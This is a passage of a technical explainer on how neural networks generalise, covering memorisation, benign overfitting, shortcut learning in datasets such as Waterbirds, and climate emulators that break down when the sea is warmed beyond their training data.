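The team also proved that a two-layer network of ReLU units with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 photographs, with 3,072 values each, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than such networks usually have.

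When trained on the true labels, the same Inception network also fitted the training set perfectly, but it scored 86% on the test set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle that the learning algorithm generalises well even though the class of models it chooses from is not simple.

Weight decay, a form of regularisation that discourages complicated fits by penalising large weights, supplied little of the missing constraint. Inception scored 86.03% on the test set with it and 85.75% without it. Training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures helped more, adding about three percentage points. The architecture made a much larger difference, since a fully connected network also fitted the training set perfectly but scored only 52% on the test set. Here again, inductive bias determined which solution the network learned among those that fit the training data equally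 well.

Training on random labels can teach a network something useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels first and then on real labels for different pictures. The first stage sometimes helped with the second because the network had learned properties of the pictures themselves. In other cases it hurt, because the network's later layers had specialised in the random task.

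### Why a perfect fit to noise can do little harm

A linear model again shows how a network with many weights can fit noise and still predict well. In this example, the answers to 200 training cases are pure noise, and the model has p features that are independent and equally large. The best prediction is always the average answer, so any reliance on the features adds error. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and runs until the training loss stops falling, the average extra error on new cases is p/(199 − p) times the noise variance when p is below 199, and 200/(p − 201) times the noise variance when p is above 201.

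| Number of features | Extra error on new cases |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 190 | 21 |
| 210 | 22 |
| 400 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

The error is worst when the number of features is close to the number of examples, because the model can then only just fit the noise, and fitting it takes huge weights. Suppose two examples have inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and noise makes their answers 1 and −1. The only weights that fit both are 21 and −20, which would give extreme predictions for most other inputs. When there are more features than examples, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero ends at the smallest weights that fit, as in the two-weight model. The more features there are, the smaller those weights can be.

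If the features also carry some real information, the test error typically falls as features are added, rises to the peak, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent in 2019, and other researchers soon found it in deep networks. The second fall depends on the training method favouring small weights among all those that fit the training data. The peak is high only if there is something like noise to fit and training continues until the fit is nearly perfect. Weight decay or early stopping can flatten the peak.

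During the second fall in the table, though, the model only moves back towards ignoring its inputs. Benign overfitting is a stronger result, in which a model fits noisy training answers exactly and still captures a real relation almost as well as possible. The earlier example with 200 training cases, 10,000 irrelevant features and one real feature with a correlation of 0.2 shows what this requires.

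If all the features are equally large, a model that fits the training answers perfectly gives the real feature only about 2% of its proper weight, and its predictions for new cases are almost useless. If the irrelevant features are instead about 3% of the size of the real one, the model still fits all 200 answers exactly, but it gives the real feature about 95% of its proper weight. Its predictions for new cases then have a correlation of about 0.16 with the answers, when the best possible is 0.20. The noise in the training answers still affects the weights of the 10,000 small features, but those weights add up to a large output only for the training examples.

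For this to work, the real relation must lie in a few features that vary a lot. There must also be many more weak features than examples, so that the stored noise barely affects new cases. But the weak features together must not vary so much that they dominate the fit. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out general conditions of this kind for linear regression in 2020.

Zhang's experiments suggest that ordinary networks meet such conditions only in part. When Zhang and colleagues randomised the labels of some of the CIFAR10 photographs, the networks fitted the wrong labels perfectly while still learning from the correct ones. But the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so fitting the noise did some harm. Both results also concern new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If the weak features were much larger in new cases than in training, the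 noise stored in their weights would no longer be harmless.

### Why some memorisation is useful

A network is usually said to have memorised an example if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. Guessing would get 10% of Zhang's random labels right, and every correct answer beyond that is memorisation.

Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that avoiding memorisation altogether can be a mistake when many kinds of case are rare. Suppose 20% of all cases belong to 10,000 rare kinds, each equally common, and a training set has 50,000 examples. Each rare kind then appears once on average, and about 37% of them appear exactly once. New cases of those kinds make up about 7% of all new cases. A network that treats single unusual examples as noise may get most of that 7% wrong, while one that memorises them has a chance of getting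 similar cases right.

A single odd example might also be a mistake, such as a wrongly labelled photograph, and the network usually cannot distinguish it from a real but rare kind. Feldman argues that memorising a mistake does little harm if few new cases resemble it, while ignoring a real rare kind lowers accuracy whenever that kind comes up again. The argument holds only if the rare kinds are numerous enough to matter together and a memorised example is a good guide to others of its kind. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found support for it in image collections, where they identified many pairs in which memorising one training picture helped the network classify a similar test picture.

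### Patterns from a handful of examples

An unusual example also contains details unrelated to its label. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) mentions a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

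To find out how few examples can have this effect, the team added an artificial pattern to a few training pictures from one category. They used CIFAR10 and two collections of 60,000 pictures each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing). The patterns included small shapes and faint or strong random speckle over the whole picture. The team then added the same pattern to test pictures and calculated a spurious score, the share of those pictures whose predicted probability for the chosen category rose by more than 0.1. They averaged this score over five networks trained with different seeds.

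With the strongest speckle, three marked pictures among 50,000 or 60,000 raised the score significantly in all six combinations of collection and category, and sometimes one was enough. Small, localised patterns generally had a weaker effect. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

The gradient helps explain why three examples can matter among so many. In the pavement model from the first section, each example changed the weight in proportion to its error times its input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the top-left corner is normally blank, so the inputs there are zero. Ordinary digits therefore have no direct effect on the weights attached to those pixels, and a few pictures with a mark there can determine them almost alone. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a linear model, in which a rare pattern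 had a sharp effect if it was strong compared with the normal variation in the same inputs. The effective sample size for such a pattern is the number of examples that contain it.

Artificial speckle is an extreme case, so the team also tested natural backgrounds, using NICO++, a collection of about 56,000 photographs of objects in six settings, such as autumn scenes or water. They removed all photographs of one setting from the training data, then put back a few that showed a single kind of object there. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs made the network mistake significantly more of the other objects in that setting for the chosen kind. Natural backgrounds can therefore have the same effect as speckle, but less reliably.

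Such patterns are also hard to find by looking for examples that a network learns slowly, a common way to estimate which ones it has memorised. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied photographs of birds in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A widely used score for a picture's difficulty changed significantly when they removed the backgrounds. An ordinary-looking bird could get a higher score than an unusual one just because its background was uncommon for its category.

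## Why does a network rely on a misleading cue when a reliable one is available?

The bird photographs at the end of the previous section come from a dataset called Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.

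| Training pictures | Number | A rule based only on the background gets |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over land | 3,498 | all right |
| Waterbirds over water | 1,057 | all right |
| Landbirds over water | 184 | all wrong |
| Waterbirds over land | 56 | all wrong |

The background rule gets 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures (95%) right and the other 240 wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so Sagawa's team also reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. For the background rule, it is 0%. The team took a ResNet-50 pretrained on other photographs and trained it until it fitted every Waterbirds training picture. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% (with the groups weighted as in the training set), but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

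*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares such networks to Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Hans presumably had no better cue, but a network trained on Waterbirds does, because the bird is visible in every picture. The same type of network reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% when Sagawa's team trained it on the same pictures with a loss that focused on the worst group.

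### Networks tend to learn simple features first

After one pass through the training pictures, the ResNet-50 had an average test accuracy of 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. Answering "landbird" every time would give an average of 77%, so to reach 93.8% the network must have classified at least three-quarters of the waterbirds over water correctly. Early in training, then, it behaved much like the background rule.

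A likely reason is that water and forest are easier to tell apart than two kinds of bird. To make this idea precise, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts it takes to separate the classes using that feature alone. It takes one cut if one class has low values and the other has high ones, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

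The team created examples with 50 features, any one of which was enough to classify every example correctly. One feature could separate the classes with a single cut in its range of values, and the other 49 needed four cuts each. To see which features a trained network relied on, the team shuffled a feature's values between examples, which destroys its relation to the answer. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once had no effect. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they did so and scored 100% when the team removed the simple one from the training data.

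The same thing happened with images that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph, where a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could get 95.4% right from the photographs alone.

In another of Shah's experiments, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, like the background in Waterbirds, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new cases. Without it, they would have scored 100%. Changing the training settings in many combinations did not help. Accuracy on the training set was above 98%, so the networks had apparently fitted most of the exceptions one by one.

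Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. After training, its weights on the simple feature were roughly √d times as large as those on the complex feature, where d is the number of inputs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They offer a definition and proofs for networks with one hidden layer. The idea that misleading cues in real data are usually the simple ones is still a hypothesis. It seems plausible for backgrounds, but a misleading cue could also be complex.

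### Why the second cue is then learned slowly

Once a network has learned the background, the loss function used for most classifiers makes it harder to learn the bird just as quickly. This function, cross-entropy, equals −ln p for each example, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so an example that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence has almost no further effect on the weights.

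We can work out the effect for Waterbirds with a simple model. It adds a background term and a bird term to get a score s for the correct answer, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At the start every score is 0, so p is 0.5 and each picture contributes 0.5 to the push on the bird term, which makes about 2,400 in total. Suppose the background term now grows much faster than the bird term. The 4,555 typical pictures push it up and the 240 exceptions push it down. The two balance when the background term reaches

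ln(4,555/240) ≈ 2.94

At that point p is 0.95 for a typical picture and 0.05 for an exception. Every picture still pushes the bird term in the right direction, but the total push is only 4,555 × 0.05 + 240 × 0.95 ≈ 456, or 19% of its starting value. Half of it comes from the 240 exceptions. Without them, the background term would keep growing and the push on the bird term would shrink towards zero.

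*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyzed how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones and named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) with points on a plane that belonged to two curved, interlocking classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored one coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and changes to the architecture made no difference.

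Pezeshki's team also proved that strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes that the network is so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights, and that the features overlap only slightly across examples. The team's experiments suggest that the effect is more general. The team also notes that starvation can be useful, since ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training.

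### Large networks can memorise the exceptions

In the Waterbirds calculation, the 240 exceptions kept the bird term growing. A large network can also fit them by memorising each one from details that few other pictures share, and Yang and colleagues showed that a few pictures are enough for a network to link such a detail to an answer. Once the network gives the exceptions a high p as well, they no longer push it to learn about birds. The ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa's team got every training picture right but only 60.0% of the test pictures in the worst group, which is what memorisation would produce.

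Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether larger models are more likely to rely on the misleading cue. They weighted the training loss so that all four groups counted equally. Because the background rule fails on two of the groups, this should remove the advantage of using it. For Waterbirds, they trained models of different sizes on features from a fixed, pretrained network. The best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training picture had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%, even though their average error was lower.

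They found a bigger difference when they trained whole networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. With extra weight on rare groups, the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for the large ones. Without that weight, it was high at every size. So memorisation can explain why giving rare groups more weight fails to correct a large network, but not why a network relies on the background in the first place.

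A large network could also learn a rule based on the bird and memorise the pictures that rule gets wrong. Sagawa's team proposes that it relies on the background instead because training favours solutions that need less memorisation. Suppose the bird rule got 8% of the training pictures wrong, perhaps because some birds are small or partly hidden. The network would then have to memorise about 384 pictures, compared with 240 for the background rule.

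To test the explanation, they simulated 3,000 examples in which the misleading inputs matched the answer in 90% of cases and were much less noisy than the reliable inputs. Larger models again had a higher worst-group error, about 55% compared with 28.5% for the best small model. But larger models did better than small ones when the misleading inputs matched the answer only half the time or were replaced with noise. Larger models did worse only when the misleading inputs matched the answer often enough, and with little enough noise, that relying on them reduced how much the model had to memorise.

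### Even a perfect cue may not be enough

Gradient descent can produce a model that relies on the background even when the bird alone is enough to classify every picture correctly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) showed this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They studied linear models and found two reasons, which they called geometric skew and statistical skew.

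Geometric skew comes from a preference for small weights. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, long training with cross-entropy moves it towards the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 (apart from an overall scaling). Suppose each picture has a number for how clearly it shows the right kind of bird, and the lowest number is 0.2 among the 4,555 typical pictures and 0.5 among the 240 exceptions. The lowest number is higher among the exceptions because a smaller group is less likely to contain an extreme case.

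A model that uses only the bird needs a weight of 5 to bring the least clear picture up to a score of 1, and the square of that weight is 25. If the background adds u to the score of a typical picture and subtracts u from the score of an exception, the conditions for a bird weight w become

0.2w + u ≥ 1 and 0.5w − u ≥ 1

The smallest solution is w ≈ 2.86 and u ≈ 0.43, with a sum of squares of only about 8.3. So the model uses the background even though the bird always indicates the correct label. If a new picture has a clarity of 0.1 and the wrong background, its score is 0.286 − 0.43, which is negative, so the model misclassifies it. A model that used only the bird, with a weight of 5, would have classified it correctly. If the lowest clarity were 0.2 in both groups, the smallest solution would give the background no weight.

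Statistical skew affects models that have not trained long enough to reach those smallest weights. Suppose every bird has a clarity of 1, so there is no geometric skew. The background still matches the answer 95% of the time, so both weights grow in the first updates. In this two-weight model, the background weight rises to about 1.47 and stays there, because at that point the exceptions lower it as much as the typical pictures raise it. The bird weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. With a step size of 1, the bird weight is about 6.1 after 1,000 updates and takes over five million updates to reach ten times the background weight. After 1,000 updates, the model would misclassify a new picture that showed the bird with a clarity of 0.2 over the wrong background.

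### The XOR theorem

Linear models show how these preferences arise, but a neural network can also build new features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result that covers this process. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method of training on random batches of data. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a rule whose answer depends on whether two inputs differ.

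Each example has d inputs, all either +1 or −1. The correct answer is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither of these inputs predicts the answer on its own, so a network has to combine them. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the correct answer except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining inputs are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers together with the usual classification loss.

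The theorem concerns very strong shortcuts, where λ shrinks faster than 1/ln d as the number of inputs, d, grows. With high probability, the trained network's accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with training that would be enough to learn XOR if the third input were random.

The proof follows the weights through training. At first the gradient pushes them directly towards using the third input, because that input is related to the answer on its own. The push towards the XOR combination is smaller by a factor of about √d. Both features grow exponentially, but the third input starts so far ahead that it soon determines nearly all the outputs. Most examples then have a high p, so their gradients shrink and the XOR feature almost stops growing. This is gradient starvation again, but in a network whose output is not a linear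 function of its weights. The result cannot be due to memorisation, because each batch consists of new examples.

Earlier theories of shortcut learning usually assumed an approximately linear network, squared error, or layers trained one at a time. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove their result without any of these simplifications. Their analysis also casts doubt on the idea that a network learns the shortcut first and the reliable feature in a separate, later phase, since the two can influence each other from the start.

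The theorem does not cover a shortcut that fails at a fixed rate, such as the background in Waterbirds, because λ must keep shrinking as d grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the shortcut dominated when λ was 0.1. When the shortcut was less reliable, some units learned XOR after about 500 updates while others kept the shortcut. A simplified calculation for one unit suggests how strongly λ affects the speed. If the shortcut is already established, the XOR feature grows at a rate of

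2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.28 for λ = 5% and 0.014 for λ = 0.1%, so learning XOR would take roughly 20 times as long with the rarer exceptions. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) also appears in the Waterbirds calculation, where the remaining push of 456 is 9.5% of 4,795.

### Is the reliable feature missing or under-used?

A network that relies on the background may have failed to learn what the birds look like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) found evidence for the second explanation in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and then tested them on birds with the background removed. The networks did about as well as networks trained without the misleading correlation. When they retrained only the last layer, on pictures where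 bird and background were unrelated, worst-group accuracy rose above 90%, so the earlier layers must already have contained enough information about the birds.

But that information need not have come from Waterbirds. Like the ResNet-50 in Sagawa's experiments, these networks had first trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The small model in the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues classified about 73% of the worst group correctly using a fixed network that had never trained on Waterbirds, so a network can contain useful information about birds before it sees the misleading backgrounds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues found in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) that the quality of the learned features depended strongly on the architecture and the earlier training.

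The networks trained on Shah's artificial data, by contrast, started from random weights, and the proof shows that their weights on the complex feature barely changed. In the XOR theorem, too, the network hardly learns the reliable feature when exceptions are very rare. Retraining the last layer would not help much in such cases, because it would have little to use.

A network that has learned the reliable feature may not keep it fully separate from the misleading one. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a weaker shortcut, different units learned the two features. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) measured how much individual units in image networks depend on misleading features and found that the features were only partially separated, to a degree that varied with the architecture. It concludes that the assumptions behind existing remedies are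 incomplete. If the same unit responds to both bird and background, changing its weight in the last layer alters the influence of both.

### Data, loss or architecture?

Researchers disagree about what causes shortcuts. The 2024 survey by Ye and colleagues lists biased selection of data, the inductive biases of learning algorithms, and training that minimises the average loss. Experiments that changed one of these factors and kept the others the same can show how much each one matters.

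The argument for blaming the data is that a network can't learn a shortcut without a misleading correlation. In Sagawa's simulation, removing the correlation removed the harm caused by using larger models. But balanced data may not prevent all such harm. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simple patterns can harm some groups even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for the model to learn.

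Those who blame average-loss training point out that relying on the misleading cue can minimise that loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in which a spurious correlation can improve performance on new cases from the training distribution. For example, a network that could recognise the bird itself only 90% of the time would be 95% accurate if it followed the background and 90% accurate if it ignored it.

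On Waterbirds, Sagawa's team raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% by minimising the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. They kept the data and architecture the same and chose settings that gave good worst-group accuracy. The improvement appeared only when they stopped training early or penalised large weights strongly. When they trained a network on the celebrity photographs until it fitted practically all of them, both losses gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A network with almost no error on any training picture has almost no loss in any group, so minimising the worst group's loss no longer leads to a different solution from minimising the average.

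Average loss cannot be the whole explanation either. In Shah's experiment with the 95% feature, relying on a complex feature would have given a lower average loss on new cases, but training did not produce that solution. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*, argue that gradient descent on cross-entropy causes such failures because it is biased toward solutions like the one in the geometric-skew example, even when the reliable feature predicts the label perfectly.

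A network's architecture affects which features are easy to learn. When trained on the pictures of stars and moons described earlier, a fully connected network learned position, while a convolutional network did not. But Shah's team found a preference for easy features in every type of network they tried, so switching architecture does not remove it. An architecture helps if it makes the misleading feature hard to learn or the reliable one easy, so whoever chooses it has to know which feature is misleading.

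We can tell whether the loss or the training method is at fault by comparing average accuracy with and without the misleading cue on new cases from the training distribution. In Shah's data, accuracy rose from 95% to 100% without the cue, so the training method was at fault. Waterbirds seems closer to a fault of the loss. Average accuracy was 97.0% for the network trained on the average loss and 93.5% for the one trained on the worst-group loss. Other effects of the changed training may explain some of that gap, but it suggests that the background helped the network with its assigned task of classifying as many pictures correctly as possible, since 95% of the backgrounds in the collection matched the bird.

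## What happens when a network trained on one climate is run in another?

Researchers can test whether an image classifier relies on backgrounds by pasting a waterbird onto a photo of a forest. They can't run an equivalent test with the real climate, because nobody has observed a world with oceans 4°C warmer. Instead, they usually compare a climate network with a physics-based model, whose conservation laws still hold in a warmer world.

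### A network trained on one simulated year

Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) ran one of the early tests in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*. Their climate model divided the planet into grid cells about 2 degrees wide, which is roughly 200 km at the equator and far larger than a cloud. To simulate clouds, the model ran a second, finer model inside every cell. This was accurate but slow, so the team trained a network to replace the finer model and the radiation calculation. The network was about 20 times faster.

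For each cell, the network received 94 numbers describing the air above it, such as the temperature and humidity at 30 heights. It returned 65 numbers, including the heating at each height and the rainfall. It had 567,361 weights, and one simulated year provided about 140 million training examples. The simulated planet was covered in water and had no seasons, and its sea temperature depended only on latitude.

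Over five simulated years in the climate it was trained on, the network reproduced average conditions, the frequency of heavy rain and the large waves of tropical weather. It also came close to conserving energy, although nothing in the training required this.

The team then warmed the sea in steps of 1 K. With 4 K of warming, the band of strong heating over the tropical rain belt became indistinct, and the temperatures were badly wrong, especially in the stratosphere. The team also trained a second network only on the planet with the 4 K warmer sea. In the original climate, its results were realistic at the equator but wrong at the poles, where the air was colder than any in its training data.

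The sea temperatures show how much of each planet was unfamiliar. According to the formula the team used, the sea ranged from 2°C near the poles to 29°C just north of the equator, so on the warmer planet it ranged from 6°C to 33°C. The first network had no examples from above a sea warmer than 29°C, but such seas cover about a third of the warmer planet. The second had none from above a sea colder than 6°C, and those cover about a quarter of the original planet. (The networks did not receive the sea temperature itself, but the air temperatures and heat fluxes they did receive depend on it.)

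A third network was trained on half a year of data from each climate. It worked in both climates and at the steps in between, which were not in its training data. Each of the other two networks had trained on the same amount of data, 140 million examples, but from only one climate. The third network's advantage therefore came from the range of conditions in its training data, not from the number of examples.

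Leaving the training range did not always cause a failure. In another test, the team made the sea up to 3 K warmer than in training on one side of the tropics and cooled it on the other. The first network's temperature errors in the lower atmosphere still stayed below 1 K. Most of the planet remained within the training range, which may have helped.

Rasp and colleagues suspect that their uniform planet made the problem worse, and a later result supports this. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025), Germain, Balogh and colleagues trained a network for storm clouds on a more realistic planet with continents and seasons. When they trained it on a warmer climate, it did about equally well in that climate and in the present one. A warm planet with seasons still has cold winters, so its data probably cover much of the air found in today's climate.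 The team also improved a network trained on present-day data by replacing absolute humidity with relative humidity, whose range changes less as the climate warms.

### Eight models and a warmer ocean

More recent networks simulate most or all of the atmosphere. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight models of this kind from six groups. AIMIP stands for AI Model Intercomparison Project. Its rules required the groups to train on the years 1979 to 2014 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The models then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, using the observed sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The last ten years served as the test period. (One model, DLESyM, had trained on data up to mid-2016, so part of the test period was not new to it.)

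The networks matched the past climate well, and most had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model included for comparison. This comparison favours the networks because the errors were measured against ERA5, the dataset they had trained on. The networks also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and so appears several times in the training data. They did less well on long-term warming, which most of them underestimated to some degree, even over the training period.

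The groups also ran their models with the sea everywhere 2 K or 4 K warmer than observed. In GFDL-CM4, air over the ocean then warms about as much as the sea, and air over land warms more. The networks' responses varied widely, possibly because of how they handle land, where there is no sea temperature and the designers have to supply another value. The table compares the two.

| Model | Value supplied over land | Air over land when the sea is warmer |
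|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Separate land values merged with sea temperatures | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the nearest seas and warmed with them | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | An average, left unchanged | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| cBottle-1.3 | A constant 290 K, left unchanged | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | An average, left unchanged | Cools |
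| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Surface temperature merged with sea temperatures | Cools |

The eighth model, NeuralGCM, is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD that shares its simulation of the atmosphere. The three models that cooled the land also warmed the air over the ocean too little.

The treatment of land alone does not explain the results. ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM-HRD both merged land and sea values but gave opposite responses, and the two ArchesWeather models did not cool the land even though their land values were left unchanged. The treatment of land may still have affected some models. DLESyM's inputs over land rose by 2 K or 4 K along with the sea, so part of its success may come from receiving warmer values there. Its designers supplied a map of land and sea to encourage the network to ignore the land values, but the network could still use them.

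Built-in physics does not fully explain the results either. NeuralGCM-HRD, a hybrid, may have done well because it computes large-scale air movements from physical equations and uses networks for the rest. But DLESyM has no such equations and also came close to GFDL-CM4.

No observations show which response is correct, because the whole ocean has never warmed uniformly with everything else unchanged. A small difference from GFDL-CM4 could be due to an error in GFDL-CM4. Cooling over land is much harder to defend, since well-understood physics predicts the opposite and land has warmed faster than the sea in ERA5 itself. Henn and colleagues also caution that a poor result in such an extreme test may be weak evidence of how useful a model is for climates close to the present one.

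The pattern resembles the underspecification that D'Amour's team found in image classifiers, though the AIMIP models also had different architectures and training methods. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) measured how much five of the AIMIP models disagreed about monthly land temperatures. The variance between models was 0.73 K² in the training period and 0.69 K² in the test period, but about doubled to 1.42 K² with the sea 2 K warmer. The test-period variance did not indicate that this would happen. The estimate for the warmer sea is uncertain, and its range of 0.78 to 1.70 K² slightly overlaps the range for the training period. The comparison also left out cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, two of the three models that cooled the land.

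Over the networks' training years, five physics-based models had a variance of 2.18 K², about three times that of the networks. The networks presumably agreed more closely because they were all trained on the same reconstruction of the weather. Their agreement about the past is therefore weak evidence that they would be accurate in a different climate.

### Carbon dioxide as a clock

The AIMIP rules did not allow models to use the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂) as an input, because it has risen so steadily that a network could infer the year from it. For example, an annual average of 363 parts per million corresponds to 1997, when one of the strongest El Niños on record began. A network could learn to associate that value with the weather of 1997 and reproduce that weather without learning how El Niño affects the atmosphere. Henn and colleagues report that earlier models had overfitted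 by using CO₂ in this way.

The second problem, as in the two-input example, is that a network can attribute warming either to CO₂ or to the sea temperature. Over a few decades, the air temperature near the surface mostly follows the sea temperature. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which physics-based models reproduced the historical warming from observed sea temperatures alone, with CO₂ held at its pre-industrial level. CO₂ is a major cause of the ocean's warming, but a model that receives the sea temperature as an input gets most of CO₂'s warming effect through that input.

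Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, tested which of these two inputs an emulator relied on. The emulator, ACE2-SHiELD, was trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020 from a physics-based model, SHiELD. They let sea temperatures change as observed from 1979 onwards but kept CO₂ at its 1979 level. The emulator's near-surface air temperature rose by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, less than in SHiELD under the same conditions. Much of the warming in its ordinary runs therefore depended on the CO₂ input.

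In the same test, the emulator correctly kept the stratosphere at a roughly constant temperature. Rising CO₂ cools the stratosphere directly, so relying on CO₂ worked there, although the same input can be misleading for other outputs.

Removing CO₂ from the inputs did not make the emulator rely on sea surface temperature instead. ACE2.1-ERA5, the version in AIMIP, was trained without CO₂ and failed to capture the historical warming trend, although a similar earlier version with CO₂ had captured it. Henn and colleagues think the missing CO₂ is the likely cause. The two versions also differed in other ways, such as how the network scales its internal values, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of CO₂. If this explanation is right, the earlier version got the trend right for the wrong reason, and comparing its temperatures with the historical record could not have revealed this.

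Sea temperature rises along with CO₂ in the training data, so even a network that isn't given CO₂ as an input can learn to associate the gas's direct effects, such as the cooling of the stratosphere, with a warmer sea. Its predictions would then be wrong if the sea warmed while CO₂ stayed the same, as in the AIMIP test.

A related emulator, ACE2-SOM, was trained on simulated climates with one, two and four times the 1997 level of CO₂. In each simulation, a simplified ocean had already adjusted to the CO₂, so high CO₂ always came with a warm sea. In a test that suddenly quadrupled CO₂, the emulated air shifted quickly towards the climate that normally goes with that level, taking about 90 days in the lower atmosphere and less than 15 in the stratosphere. In SHiELD, the stratosphere took about 60 days and the lower atmosphere warmed only gradually, because the ocean below it was still cold.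 When CO₂ changed but the surface temperature did not, the emulator also changed how much heat radiation the surface gave off, which makes no physical sense.

### Simulations that separate the two inputs

The two-input example suggests a repair, which is to add training cases in which the inputs vary independently. The real world cannot supply them, since there is only one historical record, but a physics-based model can. Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine times for five years each. The sea warmed by 1 K per year in every run, and every 30 days the CO₂ concentration jumped to a new random value:

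X = 2ⁿ X₀

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level. Each jump could therefore take the concentration anywhere from a quarter of X₀ to four times X₀. Over all nine runs, this gives about 550 random concentrations, combined with seas that were between 0 and 5 K warmer than usual. No real atmosphere would behave like this, but the concentration no longer reveals how warm the sea is.

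The team trained a new emulator on a mixture of these random runs, historical simulations and the climates that ACE2-SOM had used. For comparison, they trained a second emulator that replaced the random runs with more of the other two kinds of data. Both had 90 simulated years of training data, less than ACE2-SHiELD (about 132) or ACE2-SOM (120). Any advantage of the random runs would be due to what they contained rather than to a larger dataset.

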